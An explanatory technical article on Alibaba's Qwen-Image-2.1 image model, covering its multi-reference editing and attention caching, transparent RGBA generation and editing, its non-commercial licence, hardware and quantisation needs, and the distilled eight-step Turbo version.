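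After these phases, the team used reinforcement learning with two rewards for editing. One measures whether the model carried out the instruction, and the other measures whether it preserved the parts that should stay the same. The two rewards balance each other, since a model could score perfectly on the second by returning the input unchanged.

The team shows two examples as evidence that 2.0 preserves identity better. In one, the model must put a hat from a second picture on a cat and place a carrot and a tissue in front of it. Version 2511 changed the colour and pattern of the cat's fur, while 2.0 kept them. Two examples chosen by the developers can't show how often 2.0 succeeds, and neither uses more than two reference images.

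### July 2026: a third generation

Alibaba released the closed model Qwen-Image-3.0 on 21 July 2026. *阿里千问发布 Qwen-Image-3.0* (陈, 2026), a news item from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes it as the third-generation base model in Qwen's image generation and editing series. The model accepts prompts of up to 4,500 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for version 2.0. Qwen-Image-2.1 came out two months later but belongs to the previous generation.

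## September 2026: how Qwen-Image-2.1 combines up to ten reference images

In the AutoRef test, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 handled three or four reference images but failed with five. Qwen-Image-2.1 accepts ten, and its diffusion transformer has about a third as many parameters. Processing ten references takes a lot of computation, so Qwen changed which tokens can attend to which, and most of the computation for the references now happens only once per picture.

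### The networks involved

The diffusion transformer has 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. Its layers are single-stream, so text and image tokens pass through the same weights. The first Qwen-Image has a dual-stream design, with separate weights for text and image tokens, which interact only in attention.

Each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. The Decoder reports that in version 2.0 the feed-forward network has two parallel paths that gate each other, so one path can strengthen or suppress what the other computes. Version 2.1 may well keep that design, since it belongs to the same generation.

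Users have to load an encoder as well as the 7-billion-parameter generator. According to Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1*, a guide to running the model at home, this encoder is Qwen3-VL 8B, a language model that processes the instruction and any pictures. Together, the encoder and generator have about 15 billion parameters, not counting the VAE. The encoder finishes before the first denoising step, so software can then move it out of the graphics card's memory.

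Qwen's standard output sizes include 2048 × 2048 pixels for a square picture and 2752 × 1536 for a widescreen one. Six people side by side in the widescreen format get about 459 pixels of width each, or 256 at 1536 × 864, the size Unsloth suggests for a first test.

Qwen-Image-2.1 also runs its network less often than the earlier editors did. Many image generators run the network twice in each denoising step, once with the instruction and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

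v = v₀ + s(v₁ − v₀)

Here v₁ is the prediction with the instruction, v₀ is the prediction without it, and s is the guidance strength. If v₀ is 0.2 and v₁ is 0.5, a strength of 4 gives 1.4, which pushes the picture much harder towards the instruction. Qwen's sample code for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 uses that strength with 40 steps, so it runs the network 80 times. At a strength of 1, v₀ cancels out and each step needs only one run. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a study of how models can improve by learning from their own outputs, reports that Qwen's official software for version 2.1 is meant to run without guidance, so 40 steps need only 40 runs.

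Some other programs use different settings. Unsloth lists 20 steps and a guidance strength of 6 for stable-diffusion.cpp, so two people comparing results from the same model may have run it quite differently.

### Mixed-granularity attention

The instruction and the reference images stay the same while the model generates a picture, but in many editing models, the network's internal representation of them changes. *Beyond Attention Masks* (2026), which proposes a caching method called AnchorCache, explains that this happens because the reference tokens can attend to the noisy image, which changes at every step.

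Suppose a reference token takes 90% of its new content from other reference tokens, whose value is 1, and 10% from a token in the noisy image. If the noisy token's value is −2 in the first step and 0.5 in the twentieth, the new content is 0.7 in the first step and 0.95 in the twentieth. The next layer computes its keys and values from that content, so the keys and values from the first step are out of date by the twentieth.

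Qwen-Image-2.1 avoids this with a rule that Qwen calls mixed-granularity attention. The name probably refers to handling text token by token and pictures as whole blocks. Caching depends on preventing the instruction and reference tokens from attending to the noisy image. The noisy image's tokens can attend to everything, including one another.

A program can enforce such a rule by setting each forbidden score to minus infinity before it converts scores into weights. Since e raised to minus infinity is zero, the forbidden token contributes nothing. The process then runs as follows:

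1. The program turns the instruction and the references into tokens. These fixed tokens enter the first layer with the same numbers at every denoising step.
2. In the first layer, the fixed tokens draw information only from other fixed tokens, so their new content doesn't depend on the noisy image.
3. The second layer therefore also receives the same numbers at every step, and so does each layer after it, up to the thirty-second.
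4. During the first denoising step, the program saves the fixed tokens' keys and values from every layer in the KV cache.
5. From the second step on, the network processes only the noisy image's tokens. It compares their queries with the saved keys and with the noisy image's own new keys, and then mixes the corresponding values.

The model can discard the fixed tokens' queries after the first step, because a token's query is used only to update that token, and the fixed tokens are not updated again.

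Caching also requires the fixed tokens to be rescaled by constant factors. Diffusion transformers usually rescale the tokens in each layer by factors that depend on t, which tracks progress from pure noise to a clean picture. If the references' factors changed with t, their keys and values would change too, even if the references didn't attend to the noisy image. The factors can instead be fixed at, for example, their values for a clean picture.

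When the keys and values in every layer are the same at every step, *Beyond Attention Masks* calls the references "exactly cacheable". Using the cache then produces the same picture as recomputing everything, apart from tiny rounding differences.

### How much the cache saves

The following illustrative example assumes 4,096 tokens per image, ten references and 40 steps. It leaves out the instruction, which is short by comparison.

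The ten references and the output have 45,056 tokens in total. If every token attends to every other, each step compares 45,056² pairs, or about 2 billion, and 40 steps compare about 81 billion. With the cache, the references attend to one another only once, which takes 40,960² pairs, or 1.7 billion. In each of the 40 steps, the output's 4,096 tokens then attend to all 45,056, which adds 7.4 billion pairs over all the steps, for a total of about 9 billion.

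For n references, S steps and T tokens per image, the two totals are

recomputing: S(n + 1)²T²

caching: n²T² + S(n + 1)T²

| References | Pairs when recomputing (billions) | Pairs with the cache (billions) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 24.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 times |
| 10 | 81.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 times |

The calculation assumes that the references can all attend to one another. If each could attend only to itself, the cached total for ten references would fall to about 7.5 billion. The cache also reduces the number of tokens that the feed-forward networks process in each layer over the whole run, from 1.8 million to about 205,000.

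A 1024 × 1024 image has 4,096 tokens if each token covers 16 × 16 pixels. Unsloth advises choosing dimensions divisible by 32, which may mean each token in version 2.1 covers 32 × 32 pixels. Each image would then have a quarter as many tokens, and the pair counts would be one-sixteenth as large. The reductions in the last column would stay the same, because every term contains T².

The reduction also depends on the size of the output. If the references stay at 1024 × 1024 but the output is 2048 × 2048, the output has four times as many tokens, and the program has to recompute all of them at every step. At 16 × 16 pixels per token, recomputing everything takes 132 billion pairs and caching takes 39 billion, a reduction of only about 3.4 times. Caching also saves less when there are fewer steps. With the eight-step Turbo version, it would reduce the pairs about fivefold for ten references of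 the same size as the output.

However, the cache takes up memory. If we assume that each key and each value is a row of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, ten references of 4,096 tokens each would need about 21 GB across the 32 layers. That is more than the generator's weights occupy at the same precision. The cache would be considerably smaller if several sets of attention weights shared their keys and values, as they often do. Still, a graphics card that can generate a picture from text may run out of memory with ten large references, and the obvious remedy is to shrink the references.

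Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that the model can make images in less than 30 seconds on hardware like the RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. This figure is for image generation in general, so a request with ten reference images could take much longer.

### What fixed references give up

When references can attend to the emerging picture, the network can adjust its representation of them as the picture takes shape. For example, once it has placed a person with her back to the viewer, the tokens for her coat could carry more information about the seams on the back. With fixed references, the output's tokens can only get information about the references from keys and values that the network computed before the composition existed.

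Other researchers have tried to save computation while keeping the references adjustable. *RefAdapt-DiT* (2026) leaves attention running in both directions, predicts how much an outdated reference would affect the picture, and refreshes the references only when the predicted effect is large enough. It works with existing models but still has to recompute the references from time to time. Qwen's basic idea isn't new either. *RefAdapt-DiT* credits an earlier system, EasyControl, with changing the attention rule so that software can reuse the references' keys and values.

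A model has to learn to work under such a rule. *SpotEdit* (2025), a method that regenerates only the parts of a picture that need to change, tested storing the keys and values and reusing them in later steps. The edits became clearly less faithful, probably because the network had learned with references that changed from step to step, so the stored ones were only approximations. *SpotEdit* gets better results by waiting until the first few steps are over and then blending the stored information with the reference's. Qwen-Image-2.1 doesn't need this fix because its references stay the same at every step.

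A reference also needs access to the instruction, because only the instruction specifies which details to use. AnchorCache lets the references attend to unchanging text tokens while the program builds the cache, so the stored keys and values can already reflect the user's request. Without that access, the output's tokens would have to pick out the relevant details on their own.

### Six portraits, five inputs and ten furnishings

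Three of Qwen's demonstrations use more reference images than its earlier editors could reliably handle. One turns six portraits into a group photograph, another combines five inputs in a clothing try-on, and the third puts ten furnishings into one room.

The group photograph mainly tests whether the model can preserve each person's identity. The model could give two people the same face or mix features from two portraits. The portraits may also differ in lighting, camera angle and distance, which the model has to make consistent while keeping each person recognisable. People notice very small errors in a familiar face, so a friend of the six would judge the result more strictly than a stranger would.

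For example, in a clothing try-on, a jacket has to bend with the wearer's arms, while its buttons and pattern should stay the same. If the reference image shows someone else wearing the jacket, that person's face and hands must not appear in the result.

The room uses all ten reference images allowed. Product photographs usually fill the frame, so a table lamp can appear as large as a sofa, and the model has to infer their relative sizes from what it has learned about lamps and sofas. It also has to fit everything into one perspective. Counting the items easily reveals a missing lamp, but people could miss a slight change to a chair's legs unless they compare the chair with the original photograph. That change would matter to a customer who orders furniture based on the picture.

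Qwen chose these examples, so they show that the model can produce such pictures but not how often it succeeds. If a model gets a difficult request right one time in five, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time, and a developer can publish that one. An error also becomes more likely as the number of references grows. If the model reproduced each reference correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six portraits would come out right 74% of the time, and all ten furnishings 60% of the time. To measure the real rate, someone would have to choose a set of requests in advance and count every result.

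### Giving each image a role

With several references, the prompt has to specify what each image contributes. Qwen's two-bear example for version 2509 identifies each bear by its occupation and puts one on the left and the other on the right. This works because only one of the pictures shows a magician, but the same approach wouldn't work for five photographs of women in dark coats.

Here is an illustrative prompt for a try-on with five images:

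> Dress the woman from image 1 in the green coat from image 2 and the brown boots from image 3. She is carrying the bag from image 4. Use image 5 for the street and the evening light. Keep her face and hair as they are in image 1. Leave out the person wearing the coat in image 2.

The numbers follow the order in which the user supplies the images. Short descriptions such as "the green coat" help the model find the right image if it mixes up the numbers. The prompt specifies that the fifth image provides both the setting and the lighting. Without the prompt's last sentence, the model might add the person in image 2 to the scene.

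For a group photograph, the prompt should also give positions, such as "from left to right, the people from images 3, 1 and 5 in the front row". This specifies the arrangement and makes errors easier to find, because the user knows who should be where. For the room, it would help to give approximate sizes for the lamp and the sofa.

AutoRef's rewritten prompts didn't help version 2511 with five references. A clear prompt can resolve an ambiguity, but the model must still have learned to handle that many images.

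### Preserving faces and products

Qwen says version 2.1 improves consistency in portrait and product edits. According to *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台* (杨, 2026), a news item on the model's October arrival on Alibaba's developer platform, portrait edits keep more of a person's facial identity, and product edits preserve lettering, texture and shape "as far as possible". The item gives no measurements for either claim.

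The two tasks allow different kinds of error. A face in a new picture will usually have a new expression and new lighting, so none of its pixels need to match the reference, but the person must still be recognisable. The text on a product label must be reproduced exactly, so an edit that changes "250 g" to "260 g" is wrong even if the picture looks good.

Small lettering also depends on the VAE. Version 2.0's VAE scored 32.81 decibels on images full of text, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6 per colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale. That error hardly matters on a large heading, but errors tend to gather along sharp edges, and tiny print is almost all edges. If version 2.1's VAE performs similarly, a seller should zoom in on the label and compare it with the original before publishing the picture. Making the product larger in the frame should help, because it gives each letter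 more pixels.

### Editing one part of a picture

Users of Qwen-Image-2.1 can point to something in an image by circling an area, painting over it or supplying a separate mask, 杨 reports. This helps because written descriptions such as "the third book from the left on the second shelf" are often hard to write and easy to misread.

A coloured circle is the quickest of the three. The user draws it on the photograph and refers to it in the prompt, for example "replace the lamp in the red circle with the one from image 2". Circles in different colours can mark several places, so the user could also ask for the plant from image 3 in the blue circle. A circle shows only roughly where the object is, so the model has to work out its exact outline.

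A painted mark covers the area more fully, which helps with an irregular shape such as a stain or a trailing cable. But both kinds of mark become part of the input picture, so the model has to recognise the red line as an instruction and remove it from the result. Paint also hides what is beneath it. If a user paints over a patterned sleeve and asks for the same pattern in blue, the model may no longer have the pattern to work from.

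A mask is a separate image of the same size that marks the area to edit, commonly in white on black. It leaves the photograph untouched, so the model still receives the sleeve's full pattern. A mask is the better choice when the boundary has to be precise, when the area contains detail that the edit should preserve, or when the photograph already contains coloured circles, as a road sign or chart might. It also suits a shop that edits thousands of product photographs, because software can produce the masks automatically.

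The marked area should include everything that has to change. If the mask follows the outline of a lamp exactly, it leaves out the lamp's shadow, and the new picture may show a different lamp with the old shadow. A larger lamp would also not fit inside the mask.

Even with a mask, small changes can appear elsewhere, because the model generates the whole picture from noise and the VAE's decoder then produces every pixel. A user who needs the rest of the photograph to stay exactly the same can combine the two versions afterwards in an ordinary image editor:

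C = mE + (1 − m)O

This is the compositing formula again, with the edited picture E as the foreground, the original O as the background and the mask's value m as the alpha. Where m is 0, the result is exactly the original pixel. Values between 0 and 1 along the boundary blend the two pictures and hide the seam. The pictures must have the same size and line up exactly, so this works for replacing a lamp on a table but not for an edit that moves the camera.

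## September 2026: how Qwen-Image-2.1 makes and edits transparent images

Qwen-Image-2.1 handles transparency alongside ordinary image generation and editing. Its model card lists generating RGBA images directly, editing transparent layers and cutting subjects out of photographs, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Modell-News*. Designers need transparency when, for example, they want to use the same lamp in a photograph, a catalogue and a banner, because the lamp has to be a separate image with an alpha channel. Among Qwen's earlier open models, producing such images required a dedicated model, Qwen-Image-Layered.

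### Choosing the output in the prompt

Qwen-Image-2.1 uses the same weights for opaque and transparent images, so the user gets transparency through the prompt rather than by loading a dedicated model. Wang and colleagues found that prompts describing only the content produced largely opaque images, with alpha close to 1. To get transparent ones, they had to put each description inside Qwen's official template for RGBA images. Unsloth's instructions for transparent images are likewise separate from those for ordinary generation and editing.

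The user has to ask for a transparent background explicitly. A prompt such as "a glass bottle" doesn't specify the background, and the model's training data probably contains many more bottles on tables than on empty canvases. "A transparent bottle" is no clearer, because it could mean an ordinary photograph of clear glass.

A failed request for transparency is easy to miss. The file may still have an alpha channel, but with every value set to 1 (fully opaque), and a bottle on an opaque white background looks exactly like a cut-out bottle on a white page. Placing the image over a strong colour, such as magenta, reveals the mistake.

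### Generating several elements at once

The user can generate a transparent image from text alone. The result is one RGBA image, which can contain several elements, such as a birthday cake surrounded by balloons and loose confetti. Without native transparency, a designer would generate the scene on a plain background and then remove the background. Automatic background-removal tools often isolate one main subject, so they may discard the confetti or fill the gaps between the balloon strings, and someone then has to repair the cut-out by hand.

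Different parts of the image can also need different alpha values. One test prompt by Wang and colleagues describes a clear face shield hanging from an opaque blue headband, with droplets of mist on the shield. The headband needs an alpha of 1, the empty canvas needs 0, and the shield and droplets need values in between. A tool that only separates subject from background would make the whole shield opaque or remove it.

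### Editing a transparent image

An edit takes an RGBA image and an instruction, such as "give the astronaut a red backpack and keep the background transparent", and produces a new RGBA image. With an editor that doesn't support transparency, the designer has to place the astronaut on a plain colour, edit the picture, and cut the astronaut out again. That last step can leave traces of the plain colour in soft edges, even if the original cutout was perfect.

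The model has to change the alpha channel along with the colours, because an edit can add something where the image used to be empty. For example, a backpack added to a spacesuit covers pixels where the old alpha is 0, so reapplying the old alpha would make it invisible there. Reapplying the old alpha would work for an edit that only changes colours, such as turning a white spacesuit orange.

### Changing text on a transparent layer

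Text makes the same problem harder because a new word rarely has the same outline as the old one. Suppose a transparent layer contains the word "SALE" in brush lettering, and the user asks for "SOLD OUT". The model has to set alpha to 0 where the old letters disappear and raise it where the new ones appear, while keeping the brush style.

The output is a layer with the new words, still ready to place over a poster. To do this by hand, a designer would find a similar typeface, type the words, imitate the dry bristle marks and adjust the edges. The model is more useful when only the finished image is available, because if the original design file still has editable text, retyping it is quicker and guarantees the spelling.

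### Extracting a subject from a photograph

To extract a subject from a photograph, the user supplies the image and describes the subject. Wang and colleagues began their requests with "Extract the object described by the text, preserving fine details and transparency" and then described the target. The model outputs an RGBA layer containing only the subject, so the user doesn't have to trace an outline or refine a mask around hair or fur.

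The description has to specify what belongs to the subject, since "the woman" might or might not include her handbag, her chair or her shadow. A user who wants to put the layer back into the original photograph should also ask for the original position and scale, because the model generates a new picture and could move the subject to the centre.

Extraction can also add parts that the original image doesn't show. *ComfyUI x Qwen-Image-2.1* (萌芽站長, 2026), a tutorial for a popular program that runs image models, turns a half-length picture of a character into a full figure on a transparent background. According to the tutorial, an illustrator would usually have to extend the canvas, repaint parts of the figure and then cut it out. The model has to invent the legs and shoes, which is useful for a game character but would be a mistake in a product photograph.

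### One bottle on two backgrounds

One job can combine several of these uses. Suppose a shop has a photograph of a green glass bottle of bath oil on a pale grey sheet. The bottle has a dark cap and a paper label that reads "PINE". The shop needs the same bottle labelled "MINT", on a white product page and a navy banner.

1. The user supplies the photograph and asks for the bottle, cap and label on a transparent background, without the grey sheet or the shadow.
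2. The user places the result over white, black and magenta to look for leftover grey, missing pieces and glass that has become opaque.
3. The RGBA layer goes back into the model with the instruction to change "PINE" to "MINT", keep the rest of the bottle the same and leave the background transparent.
4. The user compares the new layer with the first one. If the glass has changed but the bottle hasn't moved, an image editor can copy just the new label onto the first layer. The label is opaque, so the first layer's alpha channel can stay as it is.
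5. The user places the finished layer over each background and adds a new shadow where the scene needs one.

The model could do steps 1 and 3 in one request, which would avoid passing the picture through the VAE twice. Doing them separately makes errors easier to trace and lets the shop reuse the first layer for other scents.

The table shows the compositing formula's results for four kinds of pixel, using (0.1, 0.1, 0.4) for navy. It includes a shadow that the user added as a separate layer.

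| Part | Colour | Alpha | Over white | Over navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper label | (0.95, 0.93, 0.88) | 1 | (0.95, 0.93, 0.88) | (0.95, 0.93, 0.88) |
| Green glass | (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.4 | (0.68, 0.84, 0.72) | (0.14, 0.30, 0.36) |
| Edge of the cap | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.60, 0.60, 0.60) | (0.15, 0.15, 0.30) |
| Shadow | (0, 0, 0) | 0.3 | (0.70, 0.70, 0.70) | (0.07, 0.07, 0.28) |

Even a crude cut-out would work for the label, which looks the same against any background, but not for the glass, whose colour depends on what is behind it. If the sheet in the photograph has a brightness of 0.8, the glass in front of it appears as (0.56, 0.72, 0.60). An extraction that treats the glass as opaque keeps that colour, so the bottle looks acceptable on the white page but has a pale, solid body on the navy banner.

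A pixel at the edge of the cap covers half cap and half sheet, so the photograph records a brightness of 0.5. Suppose the model estimates alpha correctly but leaves the colour at 0.5. Over navy, the pixel becomes (0.30, 0.30, 0.45), which is brighter than both the cap and the banner. A row of such pixels forms the light outline often seen in bad cut-outs. The model therefore has to estimate alpha correctly and also remove the sheet's contribution from the colour.

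The shadow is black with an alpha of 0.3, so it darkens any background by 30%. Its shape is less adaptable because it falls across a flat sheet in a direction set by the original lamp. It would look wrong if the banner showed the bottle against a wall. Keeping the shadow out of the bottle's layer lets the designer draw a different one for each scene.

A perfect alpha channel can't fully describe coloured glass. Suppose the real glass acts as a simple filter, passing 68% of red light, 84% of green and 72% of blue. Over white, it matches the colour of the layer in the table. Over navy, it would be (0.07, 0.08, 0.29), much darker than the layer's (0.14, 0.30, 0.36), so the layer looks slightly milky. To match the real glass over both backgrounds, the file would need separate alpha values for red, green and blue, but an RGBA image has only one per pixel. A designer may have to darken the glass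 by hand for the banner.

### What is known about the mechanism

萌芽站長 reports that Qwen-Image-2.1's VAE has four channels, so its decoder can produce alpha along with red, green and blue. Wang and colleagues got opaque images from plain prompts, which suggests that the same decoder produces both opaque and transparent images, and that the prompt changes the alpha values. An ordinary image would then have an alpha of 1 everywhere.

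A four-channel encoder can take an ordinary photograph if an alpha channel full of ones is added. Wang and colleagues did this when they tested the VAEs of OmniAlpha and AlphaVAE. For a transparent input, the encoder can use the image's real alpha channel, as Yin and colleagues' encoder for Qwen-Image-Layered does. Version 2.1 may well work this way, but Qwen hasn't explained how the model encodes RGBA inputs.

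Language models like the one that processes the instruction normally take three-channel images, so the software probably has to place a transparent input on a background colour first. If that colour is white, white lettering disappears from the language model's copy, although the VAE's latent could still contain it. A user whose white title comes back garbled could try making the letters dark, editing the words, and then turning them white again.

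Fully transparent pixels still have stored colours, which are invisible and could be anything, but a VAE has to encode them. Wang and colleagues spread the subject's colours outward into the empty area in their training images, which avoids sudden colour changes at the edges. Qwen hasn't published which colours it uses. The hidden colours can become visible if someone saves the image as a JPEG, which has no alpha channel, or shrinks it with software that averages the stored colours without weighting them by alpha.

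A similar problem arises when two programs store colour differently. Some store the subject's own colour, called straight colour, while others first multiply it by alpha. At the edge of a white letter, where alpha is 0.5, the straight value is 1 and the multiplied value is 0.5. If a program treats the multiplied value as straight and places the letter on a white page, it calculates 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which gives the letter a grey outline. The user might blame the model for this export error.

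Qwen described version 2.0 in a detailed technical report, but Wang and colleagues cite only a code repository for version 2.1. Qwen hasn't published how many transparent images it used in training, where they came from, how it measured errors in alpha, or whether it extended version 2.0's VAE or trained a new one.

The last point matters for small text, because adding alpha can make a VAE worse at ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues compared two four-channel VAEs with the RGB versions they came from. LPIPS error rose from 0.038 to 0.052 for OmniAlpha's VAE and from 0.012 to 0.048 for AlphaVAE's. The original VAEs also preserved small lettering better. Qwen hasn't published a comparable before-and-after test for version 2.1.

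### One transparent image is still one layer

An RGBA image has one colour and one alpha value per pixel, however many objects it shows, so if a balloon in the birthday picture overlaps the cake, moving the balloon would leave a hole in the cake. Elements that don't touch are easier to handle because a designer can select each one and copy it to its own layer.

Partly transparent objects are harder to separate. Where two sheets of coloured film overlap, each with an alpha of 0.5, their combined alpha is

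1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = 0.75

The file stores only the alpha of 0.75 and one mixed colour, so a single sheet of film with that alpha could produce the same pixel.

A user could get separate layers from version 2.1 by extracting the cake, the balloons and the confetti in different requests. But each request runs independently, so the same balloon string might appear in two layers or in none. Qwen-Image-Layered generates all its layers together, so it is the more natural choice for separating a finished poster into layers.

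### How the press presented the feature

On 22 September 2026, the German technology site Heise called 2.1 a new image model "mit Transparenzfeature" (with a transparency feature) in its headline. The gadget news site Fone Arena also mentioned transparency in its headline.

Other outlets led with something else. TechNode's headline said the model combines generation and editing, and its article mentioned transparency in the second paragraph. Martindale's headline for Tom's Hardware was about the model's small size and Alibaba's claim that it beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0. The French headline *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* then lists the 7 billion parameters, the light architecture, native transparency and the change of licence, in that order. Cornelißen led with the licence too, but explained native transparency more clearly than most.

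## Licence, hardware needs and the faster Turbo version, from September 2026

Anyone can download Qwen-Image-2.1 and try both features, but designers need Alibaba's permission before using the downloaded model for paid work. Earlier open models in the series did not require this.

### What the licence allows

Qwen released its first image model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It allows commercial use, redistribution and modification as long as users credit the developer and include the licence text, VentureBeat reported at the time. According to *Qwen Image Explained* (2026), a guide from the video software company invideo, Alibaba released every Qwen image model up to December 2025 on these terms, including the multi-reference editors and Qwen-Image-Layered.

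Qwen-Image-2.1 is under the Qwen Research License Agreement instead. Cornelißen quotes its second section, which permits use, copying, distribution and modification "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY". For commercial use, companies have to request a separate licence by email from the Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory.

A researcher can therefore compare the model's alpha channels with those of other models, and a shop can test whether the model reproduces product labels correctly. But on a plain reading of the licence, the shop can't use the downloaded model to make pictures for its product pages. Compressing the model doesn't change the terms. Unsloth distributes its smaller version under the same research licence, as does the user abenzerps with *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*, a set of compressed files for the faster Turbo version.

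### The case against the change

Cornelißen describes 2.1 as a strong image model that people aren't allowed to use. Teams that rely on Qwen-Image as their free option can't simply upgrade, so the older, weaker models remain the practical choice for many of them.

For multi-reference editing, the alternative to 2.1 is Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which did badly with five references in the AutoRef test. For transparency, it is Qwen-Image-Layered, which splits finished pictures well but is poor at generating layers from text. A company that needs both abilities would have to run both models, each with a generator about three times the size of 2.1's.

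Qwen-Image-2.1's licence looks more generous than the terms for its direct predecessor, Qwen-Image-2.0. As of August 2026, Alibaba offered 2.0 only through its own online services, invideo reports, so researchers couldn't download it. They can now study and modify 2.1.

Alibaba doesn't appear to have given a public reason for the change, but the licensing of its language models suggests a commercial one. In August 2026, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* reported that the company wanted a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from its next open-weight language model. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes a smaller model that companies can use freely and a much larger one with a $50 million threshold, above which they must switch to Alibaba's paid service or negotiate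 a licence. eWeek sees the free model as a way to attract developers who will pay once their products grow.

The image model only partly fits this pattern, because Alibaba restricted a 7-billion-parameter generator while leaving a 27-billion-parameter language model under Apache 2.0. Alibaba had also restricted a small model to non-commercial use before. According to *Alibaba’s Answer to DeepSeek*, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, was free only for non-commercial use, while the 7-billion version had an Apache licence. The largest of the three versions was free for developers with fewer than 100 million monthly active users.

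By early December 2026, there was no sign that Alibaba had relaxed the licence terms for 2.1. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that in November the company kept the weights of its flagship language model closed, unlike those of earlier flagships.

### "Open source" or "open weights"

TechNode called Qwen-Image-2.1 an open-source model, while gen-ai.news and Martindale called it open-weight. Anyone can download the weights, but the ban on commercial use means the model doesn't meet the most widely used definition of open source. That definition, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, rejects licences that restrict what people can use software for, and gives business use as an example.

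Apache 2.0 meets that definition, but the organisation's separate 2024 definition for AI also requires detailed information about the training data. Even the earlier Qwen image models may not meet this stricter standard. The difference between Apache 2.0 and the research licence matters more to most companies, because a developer who relies on the words "open source" could build a product on 2.1 and later find that it needs another licence.

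### Fitting the model on a graphics card

The weights have to fit in memory, and quantisation makes them smaller by rounding each parameter so that it takes up fewer bits. The size in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions, multiplied by the bits per parameter and divided by 8. This gives the following sizes for the generator and the language model that processes the instruction:

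| Bits per parameter | Generator (7 billion) | Language model (8 billion) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 GB | 16 GB | 30 GB |
| 8 | 7 GB | 8 GB | 15 GB |
| 4 | 3.5 GB | 4 GB | 7.5 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger, partly because Unsloth stores the most sensitive layers more precisely. The VAE and the computation itself also need memory.

For a graphics card with 12 to 16 GB of memory, Unsloth suggests a version with about 4 bits per parameter and a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels. For the 8-bit versions, it suggests a 24 GB card and a picture of only 512 × 512, probably because the language model stays at 16 bits in that setup. The two networks would then take up 23 GB, leaving little memory for anything else.

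Unsloth says an 8-bit version can run on a 6 GB card if the program keeps part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and moves it to the card when needed, which can be slow. The 4-bit version can run without a graphics card on a computer with 12 to 16 GB of ordinary memory. Unsloth's memory figures are for generating one image without references, and it calls them estimates, "not tested minimums". Memory figures in social media posts are best treated as unconfirmed, especially if the post leaves out the picture size, the number of bits or whether part of the model was in ordinary memory.

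Quantisation changes the pictures slightly. Unsloth measured the change for two 8-bit formats using LPIPS, where lower is better. INT8, which rounds to evenly spaced values, averaged 0.064, with a worst result of 0.167. FP8, whose values are closer together near zero, averaged 0.112, with a worst result of 0.329. Both files are a little over 7 GB, so Unsloth defaults to INT8, which changes the pictures less. Unsloth doesn't give separate results for transparent images or edits, where a small change could matter more, such as in a face or along a soft edge.

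Martindale's figure of under 30 seconds is for hardware like the RTX 3090, which has 24 GB of memory. The generator and language model don't fit on that card together at 16 bits, so the program has to compress them or remove the language model from memory after it has processed the prompt. A 2048 × 2048 pixel picture has four times as many tokens as a 1024 × 1024 one, so it takes at least about four times as long to generate.

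### Memory for ten references

The KV cache holds results computed from the reference images, so it grows with each image, and quantising the weights doesn't shrink it. By a rough estimate, ten references of 1024 × 1024 pixels take up 21 GB of cache, or about 2.1 GB each.

On a 24 GB card, the 4-bit generator and language model would leave 16.5 GB free, enough for at most seven such references. Removing the language model from memory before the first denoising step would make room for nine. All ten would fit at 512 × 512 pixels, where the cache would need about 5.4 GB in total, though with some loss of detail.

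A program could also recompute the references at every step instead of using the cache. It would then hold only one layer's keys and values at a time, but with ten references it would make roughly nine times as many attention comparisons.

### Software that runs the model

Diffusers, a widely used Python library for image models, has a dedicated pipeline for Qwen-Image-2.1. The Turbo version's download page has Qwen's instructions for generating and editing images. Unsloth's compressed files run in ComfyUI, stable-diffusion.cpp and Unsloth Desktop.

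When Unsloth added Qwen-Image-2.1 to its desktop program, users could only generate pictures from text with it. For work with reference images, Unsloth's guide recommends FLUX.2 klein, a rival model. The program also limits pictures to 2048 pixels per side, so it can produce Qwen's standard square format but none of the standard wide or tall ones, which are up to 2752 pixels long.

abenzerps offers the Turbo version in several compressed formats, including MLX for Apple computers and NVFP4, a 4-bit format for recent Nvidia cards. The download page has about 5,660 likes, compared with 496 for Qwen's own Turbo page, so there seems to be a lot of demand for smaller files.

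### Turbo: from 40 steps to 8

The Qwen team released Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo on 9 October 2026. Gen-ai.news reports that it generates and edits pictures in 8 denoising steps instead of 40. The generator still has 7 billion parameters, so Turbo is faster but needs about as much memory for its weights as the standard version.

Running the original model for only 8 steps would give poor results, because it would have to move the latent too far in each direction it predicts. Turbo's developers used step distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to reach in a few steps what the original network, the teacher, reaches in many. Developers use several forms of this technique. A simple one works as follows:

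1. The teacher starts from a noisy latent and takes five ordinary steps.
2. The program records where the latent ends up.
3. The student receives the same starting latent and learns to predict the single direction that leads straight to that point.

Suppose one number in the latent is −0.4. Each of the teacher's steps covers 0.025 of the way from noise to picture, and the directions it predicts over five steps are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Together, the five steps move the number by 0.15, to −0.25. The student covers the same distance in one step of 0.125, so it should predict a direction of 0.15 / 0.125 = 1.2. Following the teacher's first direction for the whole distance would have moved the number only to −0.275.

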